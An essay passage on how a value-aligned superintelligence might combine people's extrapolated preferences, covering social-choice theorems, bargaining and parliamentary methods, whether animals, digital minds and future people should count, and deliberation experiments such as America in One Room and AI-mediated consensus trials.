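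Reflection alone doesn't avoid the theorem, which applies to people's rankings however they arrived at them, even after a thousand years of thought. Reflection could help only by ruling out some combinations of rankings. If everyone converged on the same ranking, for example, there would be no conflicting rankings to combine.

Less agreement than that can be enough. Suppose three bears have to choose the temperature of their porridge. Papa wants it hot, Mama wants it cold, and Baby wants it warm, but they all like a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, when an odd number of voters have preferences like these, majority votes between pairs of options never form a cycle. The middle voter's favourite wins, so the porridge will be warm.

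Rankings like the three groups' don't fit this pattern however the options are ordered, as Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. If they did fit, the middle option would be nobody's last choice, but each use of the galaxies is some group's last choice. If C came to prefer minds to communities, minds would be nobody's last choice and would beat both alternatives. There is some evidence that discussion moves people's preferences towards the bears' pattern. Discussion probably does this best when everyone cares about the same thing, such as temperature or cost, but the three groups care about different things.

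A more promising way to avoid the impossibility is to use more information. Rankings omit the most useful fact in the example, that A needs only ten galaxies. Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that measuring strength separately for each person doesn't avoid the impossibility. The measurements also have to be comparable between people, and then many rules become possible.

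Asking people to grade options is a partial solution. If people call each option "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", a rule that ranks options by their median grade can meet Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for grades. Arrow came to accept this late in life. But the rule works only if people mean roughly the same thing by each grade, so it still requires a form of comparison between people.

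Asking people too few questions can also lose information about how strong their preferences are. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, a population that is indifferent between two options and one that is split into two passionate halves both divide 50–50. One comparison from each person can't tell these populations apart, but two from each person can be enough under certain assumptions.

### Adding up

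The best-known argument for adding up people's preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person has consistent preferences about gambles, of the kind that expected-utility theory requires, and that the social ranking is consistent in the same way. It also assumes that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent too. It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, give or take a constant:

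U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

To see why, suppose a coin flip decides whether B or C gets 990 galaxies. Since both groups value galaxies linearly, each thinks this gamble is exactly as good as getting 495 galaxies for certain. A gets its 10 either way. Everyone is indifferent between the coin flip and an even split, so society must be too. A rule that favoured the even split would violate this requirement, and only a weighted sum always satisfies it. Someone who cares that both groups end up with something can reject the theorem's conclusion, but must also reject one of its assumptions.

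*Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* notes that the original version of the theorem allows some people's preferences to count for more, and that equal weights are an extra assumption. The theorem also doesn't establish total utilitarianism by itself. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that the numbers represent preferences and may not measure wellbeing. For example, C's members might be no happier if more galaxies they will never see were left untouched.

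To apply the sum to the example, score each group's worst outcome 0 and its best 1, and weight the groups by their numbers. If A gets a galaxies, B gets b and C gets c, then

U = 0.40 × min(a, 10)/10 + 0.35 × b/1000 + 0.25 × c/1000

Each of A's first ten galaxies adds 0.04 to the sum. Each galaxy given to B adds 0.00035, and each given to C adds 0.00025. The sum is therefore largest when A gets 10, B gets 990 and C gets nothing. C would still get nothing if B had 31 per cent of the population and C had 29. Yet splitting the 990 galaxies evenly between B and C would lower the sum only from about 0.75 to 0.70.

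### Comparing one person's wishes with another's

The weak point of this calculation is the scale. As *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains, a utility function represents one person's preferences and its unit is arbitrary. If we double all of C's numbers, they describe C's preferences just as well. But a galaxy of nature then adds 0.0005 to the sum, so all 990 galaxies move from B to C.

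Scoring everyone from 0 to 1 treats the distance between worst and best as equally important for each person. This favours people who are easily satisfied. One of A's first ten galaxies counts about 114 times as much as one of B's. It also favours people who pretend to be easily satisfied. If C claimed that 500 galaxies of nature would be enough, each galaxy would add 0.25/500 = 0.0005, more than a galaxy given to B would add, so C would get 500 galaxies instead of none. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that no efficient way of scaling utilities is immune to lying unless it makes somebody a dictator. A machine that worked out people's preferences without asking them might avoid the problem of lying, but it would still need a scale.

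The paper on statistical normalization defends a different scale, on which everyone's utilities have the same variance across the possible options. It is mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, and it aims to give theories an equal say. In one example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives 1 per cent to the view that lying is absolutely wrong. If both views are scaled to the same range, a lie is as bad on one as ten billion lives of agony are on the other, so Sophie must not lie even to save her family from a murderer. Equal variance reduces the influence of a view on which almost every option is either fine or forbidden. The same reasoning applies to people, perhaps more naturally, since one can be unfair to a person but arguably not to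 a theory.

Equal variance has a problem too, because the variance depends on which options we include and how much weight each gets. Suppose we measure it over ten plans, of which five fill every galaxy with minds, four with communities and one with nature. On the 0-to-1 scale, the standard deviation of utilities is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 for B and √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 for C. Dividing each group's weight by its standard deviation to equalise them gives 0.35/0.5 = 0.70 for B and 0.25/0.3 ≈ 0.83 for C, so C now gets 990 galaxies and B gets none. If we replace one of the five plans for minds with a second plan for nature, the adjusted weights become 0.71 for B and 0.63 for C, and B gets all 990 back.

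Those ten plans served only to set the scale. No galaxy was going to be used according to any of them, yet changing one reversed nearly the whole result. Neither method is designed to find out how much more B cares than C, if there is a fact about that. If there is no such fact, choosing a scale is a decision about fairness, and people who disagree about nature and minds may disagree about fairness too.

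### Bargaining

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950 that doesn't need a common scale. It starts from a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails, and maximises the product of everyone's gains over it. If group i has utility uᵢ from a division and dᵢ at the disagreement point, the best division maximises

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B) × (u_C − d_C)

Doubling C's numbers doubles every product, so the same division still has the largest product. If everyone gets nothing when talks fail, A gets its 10 galaxies and B and C get 495 each, because an even split of the remainder maximises b × c. The plan that maximised the sum has a product of zero, because C gains nothing from it.

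This calculation treats each group as a single bargainer and ignores that B is larger than C. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) uses a version that raises each group's gain to the power of its share. This version gives B 577.5 galaxies and C 412.5, and splitting B into two smaller groups with the same wishes would not change the result.

The result now depends heavily on the disagreement point. If B could secure 300 galaxies alone, perhaps because it had the fastest spacecraft, the unweighted solution would maximise (b − 300) × c. A would still get 10, but B would get 645 and C 345. B would gain because it was less dependent on a deal, and so more powerful, not because its values had become better or more popular. Threats can also shift the disagreement point. When a machine works out the bargain on everyone's behalf, no negotiation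 actually breaks down, so its designers have to choose what to assume would happen without a deal.

They could divide the galaxies in proportion to each group's size, giving A 400, B 350 and C 250, and then bargain from there. The initial split wastes 390 galaxies on A. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a similar approach to moral uncertainty, in which each theory receives a share of a person's resources and the theories' representatives then bargain. In the example, A has nothing to gain from a deal, so we have to leave it out of Nash's product, which would otherwise always be zero. If A gives up its spare galaxies and B and C share them equally, A ends up with 10, B with 545 and C with 445. Such exchanges between people with different values are the simplest cases of moral trade.

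Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine James, who is unsure whether helping the poor or helping animals does more good. If both views are linear, adding up usually means giving everything to one cause, whereas Nash's solution means dividing the money. Many people would prefer to divide it. However, because Nash's solution multiplies expected utilities, it treats dividing the money and tossing a suitably weighted coin to choose one cause as equally good. Likewise, it treats giving B and C 495 galaxies each and tossing a coin for all 990 as equally good. Anyone who likes the even split because each group ends up with something therefore needs a reason beyond Nash's solution to prefer it to the coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that, for moral uncertainty, bargaining is worse than at least one way of adding up.

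Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed another bargaining solution in 1975, which gives every party the same fraction of the most it could gain. If all three start with nothing, A would get about 5 galaxies and B and C about 497.5 each, leaving all three just under half satisfied. A would lose half of what it wants so that B and C could each have two and a half more galaxies, which seems a poor trade unless equality matters a great deal.

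### A parliament

Bostrom suggested another method in 2006 and developed it with the philosopher Toby Ord. In it, a person who is unsure about morality imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be right. For the three groups, we can instead give each group delegates in proportion to its size.

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest that the delegates negotiate and then vote, expecting each option's chance of winning to equal its share of the votes. The delegates then expect even a small minority to have some chance of getting its way, so the others have a reason to offer it something.

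If the groups failed to agree, communities would have a 40 per cent chance of filling every galaxy, minds 35 per cent and nature 25 per cent. B values its chance as much as 350 galaxies, and C values its chance as much as 250. A would have a 40 per cent chance of being satisfied, which it values as much as 4 galaxies. All three groups would prefer any division that gives each of them more than these amounts, including all the results of Nash's solution above. C would reject the plan that gives B 990 galaxies. But the parliament doesn't settle on one division. If A gets 10 galaxies, B could get anything between 350 and 740.

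Newberry and Ord don't want an unpopular option to win by luck, so they have the delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. This works for imaginary delegates because they can't find out. Real people would find out, and then B and C, with 60 per cent of the votes between them, could take 500 galaxies each and leave A with none.

The parliament can also go in circles if it decides one question at a time. Negotiating every decision at once would prevent this, but Newberry and Ord admit that it would be hopelessly complicated. Bargaining has a similar problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who divides her confidence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give money to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. Utilitarianism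 gives most weight to the choice about money, and common-sense morality to the choice about killing. If Jenny treats the choices separately, Nash's solution has her toss a coin for each, and both views score 0 on average, on a scale from −10 to 10. If she treats them together, it has her let the two die and give the money to reduce extinction risk, and both views score 9.

For the same reason, it probably makes sense to decide about all the galaxies together. Someone who looked at one galaxy at a time could easily miss that A needs only ten of them.

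### What every method agrees on

The table gives the number of galaxies that go to each use.

| Method | Communities | Minds | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on one use, Borda count | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Vote on one use, instant runoff | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain split by numbers | 400 | 350 | 250 |
| Sum on 0-to-1 scales | 10 | 990 | 0 |
| Nash, groups count equally | 10 | 495 | 495 |
| Nash, weighted by numbers | 10 | 577.5 | 412.5 |
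| Nash, B can secure 300 alone | 10 | 645 | 345 |
| Equal fractions of the possible gain | 5 | 497.5 | 497.5 |

B's preferences are the same in every row, yet the futures range from 0 to 100 points when judged by them. So someone with a linear view learns little from being told that people's idealised preferences will guide the future, unless they also know the rule for combining them. A's position is much safer. Satisfying A completely takes only 1 per cent of the galaxies, and every method that divides the galaxies does this except the one that requires equal fractions. But a vote on a single use for all the galaxies can still leave A with nothing.

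No rule can give both B and C more than half of what they want, because every galaxy one gets is lost to the other. They could both do better only by finding a use they both value, such as happy minds that live in a galaxy without disturbing it.

Under every method, no group does worse than it would in a universe of paperclips, and at least one does better. This is the only favourable result that holds under every method, and it assumes that nobody strongly objects to the other groups' projects. If C thought a universe full of minds was worse than one full of paperclips, the maximal lottery would still give minds a 20 per cent chance of filling every galaxy.

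Even unanimous agreement is safe only if the machine learns it correctly. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a scoring function fitted to people's choices can rank two answers the wrong way round even when everyone prefers the same one. This can happen when the function scores answers by a limited set of features, because the best fit to all the comparisons together may get a unanimous one wrong.

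## Who is counted: from living humans to all sentient beings

The three groups that divided a thousand galaxies consisted only of living humans. Animals and anyone who might exist later had no say, although the decision would affect them too. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition also extrapolates only the volition of people alive when the machine starts. Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes extending it to every sentient being, meaning every being that can have good or bad experiences.

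### Extrapolating squirrels and infants

Moret argues that an AI could extrapolate a squirrel's wishes even though the squirrel can't reflect on its values. He says that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, so the AI would have to do it in both cases. It would build a detailed model of the squirrel's mind, give it more knowledge, more time and better reasoning, and find out what the improved mind would want, without changing the squirrel itself. Moret admits that nobody knows what such a mind would want, but he thinks every sentient being at least wants good experiences and wants to avoid bad ones.

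That minimal wish needs hardly any extrapolation, but designers would have very little to guide them beyond it. Yudkowsky's definition depends on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, and a squirrel presumably has no wishes about what kind of squirrel to be. The definition also supposes that people had grown up farther together, so designers would have to decide whether the squirrel grows up among squirrels, humans or other improved animals. Once the modelled squirrel could understand questions about galaxies, most of its opinions would probably come from how its designers had improved it. The machine could instead follow Railton and work out what the improved squirrel would want for its ordinary self. That might be food, safety and other squirrels, which is useful to know but doesn't determine how a galaxy should be used.

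Infants raise a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky considered what might happen if a machine extrapolated a six-month-old's wishes literally. The baby's parents expect it to become an adult, but the baby has no such aim. With more knowledge and faster thought, it might become a super-infant that never develops into a human adult. He thought that allowing this would mean following a philosophical argument to a disastrous conclusion, and he expected that most people, under extrapolation, would want to forbid it. They might want to require young minds to grow up before choosing what to become, so that a six-year-old, for example, might have to reach eighteen first. He allowed that a much later civilisation might disagree and let infants follow their own extrapolated wishes.

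Yudkowsky's later version explicitly includes very young children among the people to extrapolate. A designer could take each baby through an ordinary childhood before extrapolating any further. The same baby would become a different adult in a different family, and preferring an ordinary childhood is already a value judgment, though one that nearly everyone would accept. A squirrel's ordinary development never leads it to have opinions about galaxies. This is a reason to treat the extrapolated opinions of infants and squirrels differently, but not to care less about a squirrel's pain.

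### Letting humans decide whom to add

Moret argues for including animals mainly by analogy. If developers extrapolated only men's preferences, women would count only as far as men cared about them on reflection. Men might turn out to care a great deal, but few people would accept that as a reason to leave women out. Moret thinks animals would be in a worse position than the women in this example, because people care less about beings unlike themselves and already make vast numbers of animals suffer on factory farms. He fears that the same neglect, spread across space or extended to digital minds, could cause astronomical suffering.

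Yudkowsky's plan was to start with living humans and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to give chimpanzees citizenship in the next round. On Arbital he later gave three reasons for leaving mammals out at the start:

- People might be wrong to think that mammals matter. If mammals do matter, extrapolated humans will realise this and act on it, whereas including them from the start could make a mistake permanent.
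- Caring about an animal's welfare doesn't commit anyone to following its extrapolated wishes. Extrapolated animals might outvote humans and choose to become "God-Emperors" who rule over other, suffering animals.
- People disagree about animals, and a fair procedure shouldn't settle the disagreement in advance. Those who care about animals can spend part of their own influence on protecting them.

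Yudkowsky noticed that the first two reasons would also allow the project's contributors to extrapolate only their own wishes, because they could be wrong to include everyone else and other people's extrapolated wishes might be horrible. He therefore relied mainly on the third reason. Living people can withdraw their support or fight over who controls the machine, and "everyone alive" is a simple group for them to agree on. He left out animals and the dead, who can't withdraw support or fight for control.

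Like animals, newborn babies and tribes that have never heard of AI can't do anything about the machine, but Yudkowsky included them. He thought it would be unkind to ignore powerless people who will live in the future the machine creates, and that their relatives might take offence. Animals will live in that future too, and some humans would take offence if they were ignored. Simplicity is a good reason for rivals to accept a boundary, but it doesn't make the boundary fair to those outside it. Moret points out that extrapolating a single person's preferences would be even simpler.

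### What including animals would cost

If humans would include animals after reflection anyway, the loss from including them from the start may be small, depending on what the animals want. Suppose animals form a group D with 80 per cent of the population, and the human groups A, B and C have 8, 7 and 5 per cent. The table shows the divisions with the largest sum on 0-to-1 scales, as before.

| Who counts | Communities (A) | Minds (B) | Nature (C) | Animals' wishes (D) |
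|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 10 | 990 | 0 | 0 |
| Animals too, if 10 galaxies satisfy them | 10 | 980 | 0 | 10 |
| Animals too, if they always want more | 10 | 0 | 0 | 990 |

If the animals want only safe and pleasant lives, B loses ten galaxies out of 990. If their improved models have ambitions for the whole universe, B loses everything. Humans who would gladly protect animals might still refuse to let them decide what happens to nearly every galaxy. So the reply that humans would include animals on reflection is ambiguous. It could mean that humans would protect animals or that they would give them an equal say, which requires giving up much more.

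If humans would not protect animals even after reflection, then whether animals are protected depends on whose preferences are extrapolated. Yudkowsky thinks a small minority who cared strongly about animals could protect them, since few people would gain much from hurting animals once they had a superintelligence. That is plausible if the majority is indifferent, but not if many people badly want something that harms animals. He also argues that if extrapolated humans decided against animals, then including animals wasn't right, but this follows only if "right" means what those humans would decide.

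On a suffering-focused view, even a small chance of neglect could easily outweigh B's ten galaxies. But by many people's reflective values, even a universe without suffering might be worth little more than one full of paperclips if it were arranged to suit improved squirrels. Moret answers the worry about violent animals by pointing out that their victims would count too, and would have the strongest possible wish not to suffer. This is a good reply about cruelty, but it doesn't address the worry that humans would lose nearly all influence.

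A less demanding option is to guarantee protection for animals without giving them an equal say. Yudkowsky would probably object, as he did to a bill of rights, that the programmers would be fixing part of the outcome in advance. But they also fix part of it by deciding that only humans count at the start.

Moret himself is unsure whether anyone should try to include all sentient beings in practice. A machine built to value digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then fail to recognise their suffering, whereas a machine that didn't value them would have less reason to create them. Trying to include animals against strong opposition could also provoke a backlash that left them worse off. Suppose, using invented figures, that extrapolating only humans' preferences carries a 5 per cent chance of losing 400 points, and extrapolating those of all sentient beings carries a 1 per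 cent chance of losing 3,000. The expected losses are 20 and 30 points, so including everyone would be the worse choice. Nobody has good estimates of the real figures.

### Choices that designers can't hand over

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers can't avoid deciding who should count by asking the machine to work it out. Before a machine can follow a society's values, its designers have to decide who has standing (whose values count), how to measure those values and how to combine them. A society can revise these decisions later, but only through a procedure that already includes some answer to each.

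Suppose there are 100 humans and 60 chimpanzees. After extrapolation, 70 of the humans want to exclude chimpanzees, and the other 30 humans and all the chimpanzees want to include them. If only humans vote, they exclude chimpanzees by 70 to 30. If everyone votes, chimpanzees stay in by 90 to 70. Each group of voters endorses its own membership, so the designers can't use a vote to decide which group to start with.

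Baum gives the example of women in the United States, who first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. This supports Yudkowsky, since a restricted group did choose to include others. It also supports Moret, because women had to wait for generations, and a machine might divide the galaxies before anyone extended the vote.

How people's values are measured can matter as much as whose values are counted. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses compared with present ones. The discount rates ranged from −6 per cent, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which it doesn't matter at all. Some of this variation arose because the studies covered different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to the methods. A machine could therefore save resources for distant generations or use everything now, depending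 on how its designers measured the same people's values. Animals and future people can't answer surveys, so someone else would have to judge what they want.

Baum thinks these decisions can matter more than whether a machine consults society at all. A machine that follows combined wishes and one that follows a fixed moral theory might behave similarly if both count future generations, whereas two machines that follow combined wishes might behave very differently if only one of them does.

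People could also change the result by changing who is alive. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) imagines one country that invests in AI and another that invests in weapons. The first builds a superintelligence that follows the values of everyone alive. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the superintelligence adopts the killers' values. Counting everyone who was alive on some earlier date would remove the incentive to kill, but it wouldn't correct for older killings, such as the genocides that reduced the number of Indigenous people and therefore the weight of their values. Baum argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to decide which changes to the population are acceptable. They can't get that standard from society's combined values, because changes to the population alter those values.

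### Minds that can be copied

People who could run on computers could gain influence more easily by copying themselves than by killing others. Suppose 1,000 people each count once, and one of them makes 9,000 copies of herself. Now 9,001 of 10,000 people hold her view, so its share of the count has risen from 0.1 to about 90 per cent without her persuading anyone.

Having children can also add supporters to a view, but much more slowly. If one person's descendants doubled every generation and all agreed, while the rest of the population stayed at 999, they would need about thirteen generations to reach a similar share. That is more than 300 years, and in practice many of the descendants would change their minds in that time. "One person, one vote" works partly because people reproduce slowly. *Ideas wanted*, a post on LessWrong, asks whether democracy could survive when people can copy themselves.

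One proposed limit is to divide a person's vote among her copies. The 9,001 would then share one vote, and copying would bring no advantage. But suppose the copies go on to live separate lives, and the other 999 people want to use the copies' computers for something else. The 999 would outvote 90 per cent of the population by 999 votes to 1. The rule also doesn't cover new minds that are designed to share her view but aren't copies of anyone.

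Another proposal is to give copies full votes only after they have lived apart for some years. This would slow the takeover but not prevent it, since someone could make the copies years in advance. Requiring copies to differ by some minimum amount would be easy to get around, because they could differ in trivial ways, such as their taste in music, and still agree on how to use every galaxy. A fixed list of voters would prevent the takeover, but it would also permanently exclude every new mind, however independent it became.

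To Baum, denying AIs the vote because they would win is comparable to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority kept the vote from a black majority. The comparison is strong if the copies have become separate people with interests of their own, but weaker if someone made them yesterday to win today's vote. In either case, the copies could have full protection against suffering before anyone decided how much say they should have over the galaxies.

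Digital minds could have a strong claim to resources even without extra votes. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers minds that get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. A total utilitarian would give such minds nearly everything. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a compromise in which they get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. If the resources were 20 billion galaxies, humans would keep two million. That would be ample for people like those in group A, but people like those in group C would lose almost everything they wanted.

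### People whose existence depends on the decision

Future people could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, so leaving them out could be the largest omission. Moret rejects the obvious way to include them, which is to have the machine satisfy the wishes of everyone who will exist after it acts, because the machine could choose whom to satisfy by creating them. Suppose there are 10 billion people, and the machine creates a trillion minds that each want only one light to stay on. If it keeps the lights on and leaves the people 60 per cent satisfied, average satisfaction is 99.6 per cent. If it keeps the lights on but the people's satisfaction drops to zero, the average is still 99.0 per cent.

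Moret proposes instead that the machine follow the extrapolated wishes of only the beings that exist at each moment, adding new beings as they arrive. Those wishes would also determine whom it creates. The existing beings would know that newcomers' wishes would count too, so they would have good reason not to create a trillion minds obsessed with lights. The same rule would prevent our copier from taking over, provided that the machine controlled all copying and most of the others objected.

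But a majority could use the rule to entrench itself. If 60 people out of 100 share a view and decide by majority vote to create 900 others who agree with them, their share rises from 60 to 96 per cent. Newcomers also have no say in anything irreversible that happened before they arrived. Moret expects that new beings' wishes would end any suffering almost as soon as those beings exist. This is plausible if the machine can still change course, but it couldn't help them if an earlier decision had permanently given their galaxy to someone else.

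Giving future people a say from the beginning is hard because different decisions would create different people. Baum's example is posthumans, people changed so much by technology that they are no longer ordinary humans. A survey found that most Americans opposed several kinds of human enhancement, so if only humans count, posthumans might never exist. Baum suggests that a machine could weigh posthumans' desire to exist against humans' desire to stay human. But posthumans who never exist would never have that desire, and if merely possible beings count, designers would also have to consider possible beings who would love a universe of paperclips.

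Representatives could speak for future people, as Baum suggests, but they would need to know which future people they represented. If group B gets the galaxies, they will contain enormous numbers of happy minds, most of whom will presumably be glad that B won, but those minds will never exist if C gets the galaxies instead. Adding up the satisfied wishes of everyone who would exist under each plan favours B, because its plan creates far more beings. Counting only those who would exist under both plans leaves out nearly all of B's happy minds. Designers who choose either rule have therefore largely decided between B and C before they consult anyone.

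## Trials in which people reflected and their views were combined

There is little direct evidence on whether reflection makes people's views more alike. Some of it comes from trials with living adults, since future people and animals can't take part. Researchers have asked thousands of adults to think longer about an issue, discuss it, or help combine their views.

Agreement at the end of these trials does not by itself show that people's values have converged, which would require them to care about the same things for their own sake. Suppose Ann and Ben disagree about a tax on meat, and after a day's discussion both support it. Ann may want to spare animals while Ben wants to protect the climate, in which case Ben would drop his support if somebody bred cattle that emit no methane. Or suppose Ben still opposes the tax but accepts it because he thinks the discussion was fair.

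### Philosophers and the order of cases

Professional philosophers have practised careful reflection for years, so irrelevant details might sway them less than they sway other people. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this by giving philosophers and other academics two well-known puzzles.

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one other person, for example by diverting the trolley onto a side track or pushing a man in front of it. People's verdict on one case shouldn't depend on which case they read first. The other puzzle was a version of the "Asian disease" scenario, in which a disease threatens 600 people. In the standard version, one programme saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and otherwise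 saves nobody. Many people switch to the gamble when the first programme is described as one in which 400 people die, even though its outcome is the same.

The philosophers' judgements depended on order and wording at least as much as the other academics' did. The effects were no smaller when participants had to wait and the researchers encouraged them to think of other ways to describe the case. According to *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, an earlier draft of the research, the effects were also no smaller among people who claimed expertise on the issues in question.

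Philosophical training and a pause for thought are therefore not enough to remove these effects. This makes it more plausible that Maya's conclusions would depend on which argument she heard first, but it doesn't show that the order of two cases would still matter to her a year later. A machine that extrapolated people's wishes could also show each simulated person the cases in many orders and average the answers.

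Averaging wouldn't help if people differ for lasting reasons. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, found that extraversion, a personality trait, predicted even experts' judgements on those subjects. If such differences persist after any amount of argument, extraverts and introverts who know the same facts may reach different values after reflection.

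### A weekend in one room

In 2019, 523 registered voters from 47 American states spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy and taxes, the environment, and foreign policy. The event, America in One Room, was a deliberative poll, in which participants answer a set of questions, discuss the issues in groups with neutral, trained moderators, and then answer the same questions again. A control group of 844 people answered the questions without attending (Dennis, Fishkin and colleagues, *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*).

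In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) found that Democrats and Republicans were extremely far apart on 26 of 49 policy proposals before a weekend of deliberation. Afterwards they were closer on 22 of the 26, with 19 of those changes statistically significant, and participants disliked the other party much less. In a later poll in the series, on democratic reform, the parties again made many significant moves towards agreement, according to Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*.

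The average views of two parties can move closer together while individual people's views move further apart. Suppose two Democrats rate a proposal 10 and 6 out of 10, and two Republicans rate it 4 and 0. The party averages are 8 and 2. If the Democrats move to 10 and 2 and the Republicans to 8 and 0, the averages become 6 and 4. The gap between the parties shrinks from 6 points to 2, but the four ratings are more spread out than before. The 2019 results may not have come about this way, but party averages alone can't rule it out.

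PolicyEd (2022), an educational site of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, reports that participants eventually returned to their old policy views but were more likely to take part in civic life in the long run.

It is hard to say whether the weekend views or the later ones are closer to what these people would want on reflection. By the end of the weekend they were better informed and had listened to the other side, but they may also have wanted to get on with the people in the room. Their later views had more time to settle, but among the same friends, news and party loyalties as before. Yudkowsky's clause about people who "had grown up farther together" seems to favour the weekend views, while a definition that required views to last would favour the old ones.

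### Which value is wiser?

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to combine people's values without simply counting votes for each. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and politics, who typically spent about 15 minutes with a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each person chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used.

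The program interviewed participants about what the chatbot should pay attention to when answering, and wrote the result on a "values card". If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the program asked what they had paid attention to in their own important choices. The instruction on one card might be to help the girl find people with more life experience, and on another to help her make her own choice.

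Participants then read short stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result was a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. They used PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages, to find the best values for a given situation. A value scores well if arrows lead to it from other values that score well.

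Ranking values by PageRank can bring out the views of people with relevant experience even if nobody decides in advance who the experts are. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more people's judgements were added, "informed autonomy" rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes.

About 89 per cent of participants thought the procedure had given their own value a fair place, even if others had judged a different value wiser. The graph was surprisingly coherent, with only one small cycle, and the researchers had to leave a conflict unresolved only about 4 per cent of the time.

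This is weaker evidence of shared values than it seems. The 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, and 100 arrows connect at most 3 per cent of them, so there were few opportunities for circles. Participants were also asked how a chatbot should advise a girl, not whether abortion is wrong, and people who disagree completely about abortion can agree that she should get help to think clearly.

The stories are a bigger problem, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A good writer could probably make many of the opposite changes look wise too, as in Carlsmith's imagined novel that turns altruists into egoists. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Researchers could test this by showing half the participants a story that makes the opposite change look wise.

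They offer the moral graph as an alternative to CEV, which they think treats people as black boxes whose wishes a machine has to guess. Anyone can inspect the graph and trace a value back to the people who proposed it. They hope a superintelligence could add arrows to the graph for humans to check. Such checking would be safer than trusting an extrapolation nobody can follow, but it would limit moral progress to steps that people can recognise as progress, which Yudkowsky would call a short or medium distance.

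### Statements that everyone can sign

The other well-known trial from 2024 used a language model as a mediator. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups discussed divisive topics such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. Each person wrote an opinion, the model drafted a statement for the group, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. The researchers called the model the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

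Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators. They also often changed their own views, and groups were less divided afterwards, unlike groups whose members only read one another's opinions. So mediation seems to have done more than produce wording that people could tolerate.

But the researchers had trained the model to maximise the group's approval, and people may approve of a statement either because it expresses common ground or because it leaves out whatever they disagree about. Vague statements do well in other procedures too. For Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, members of the public proposed principles for a model and voted on one another's proposals. The resulting list shared about half its values with the company's own. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the principles with broad support included "The AI should always do the right thing",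 which nearly everyone can accept because it leaves open what the right thing is.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, met a similar difficulty. They had language models play members of the public, and gave each an AI agent to represent it in writing rules for large groups of AIs. In 1,000 of these discussions, the agents always agreed by the first round in which they were allowed to stop. To get lasting disagreement, the researchers made them divide a fixed budget among four priorities instead. Simulated people may be more agreeable than real ones, but groups A, B and C could likewise all sign a statement that the future should be full of valuable things and still disagree about what to do with the galaxies.

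### What developers have asked since

AI developers have since consulted larger and more varied groups, though mostly without discussion. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four possible answers to questions on sensitive subjects. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with that ranking about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI adopted some changes based on the disagreements and rejected or postponed others.

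The 80 per cent figure measures how often people agreed with a model's interpretation of a document, not how often they agreed with each other. Two people who each match the model on 80 of 100 comparisons could match each other on anywhere from 60 to 100. OpenAI also acknowledges that participants judged answers in isolation, without weighing principles against each other, and would need more time to deliberate.

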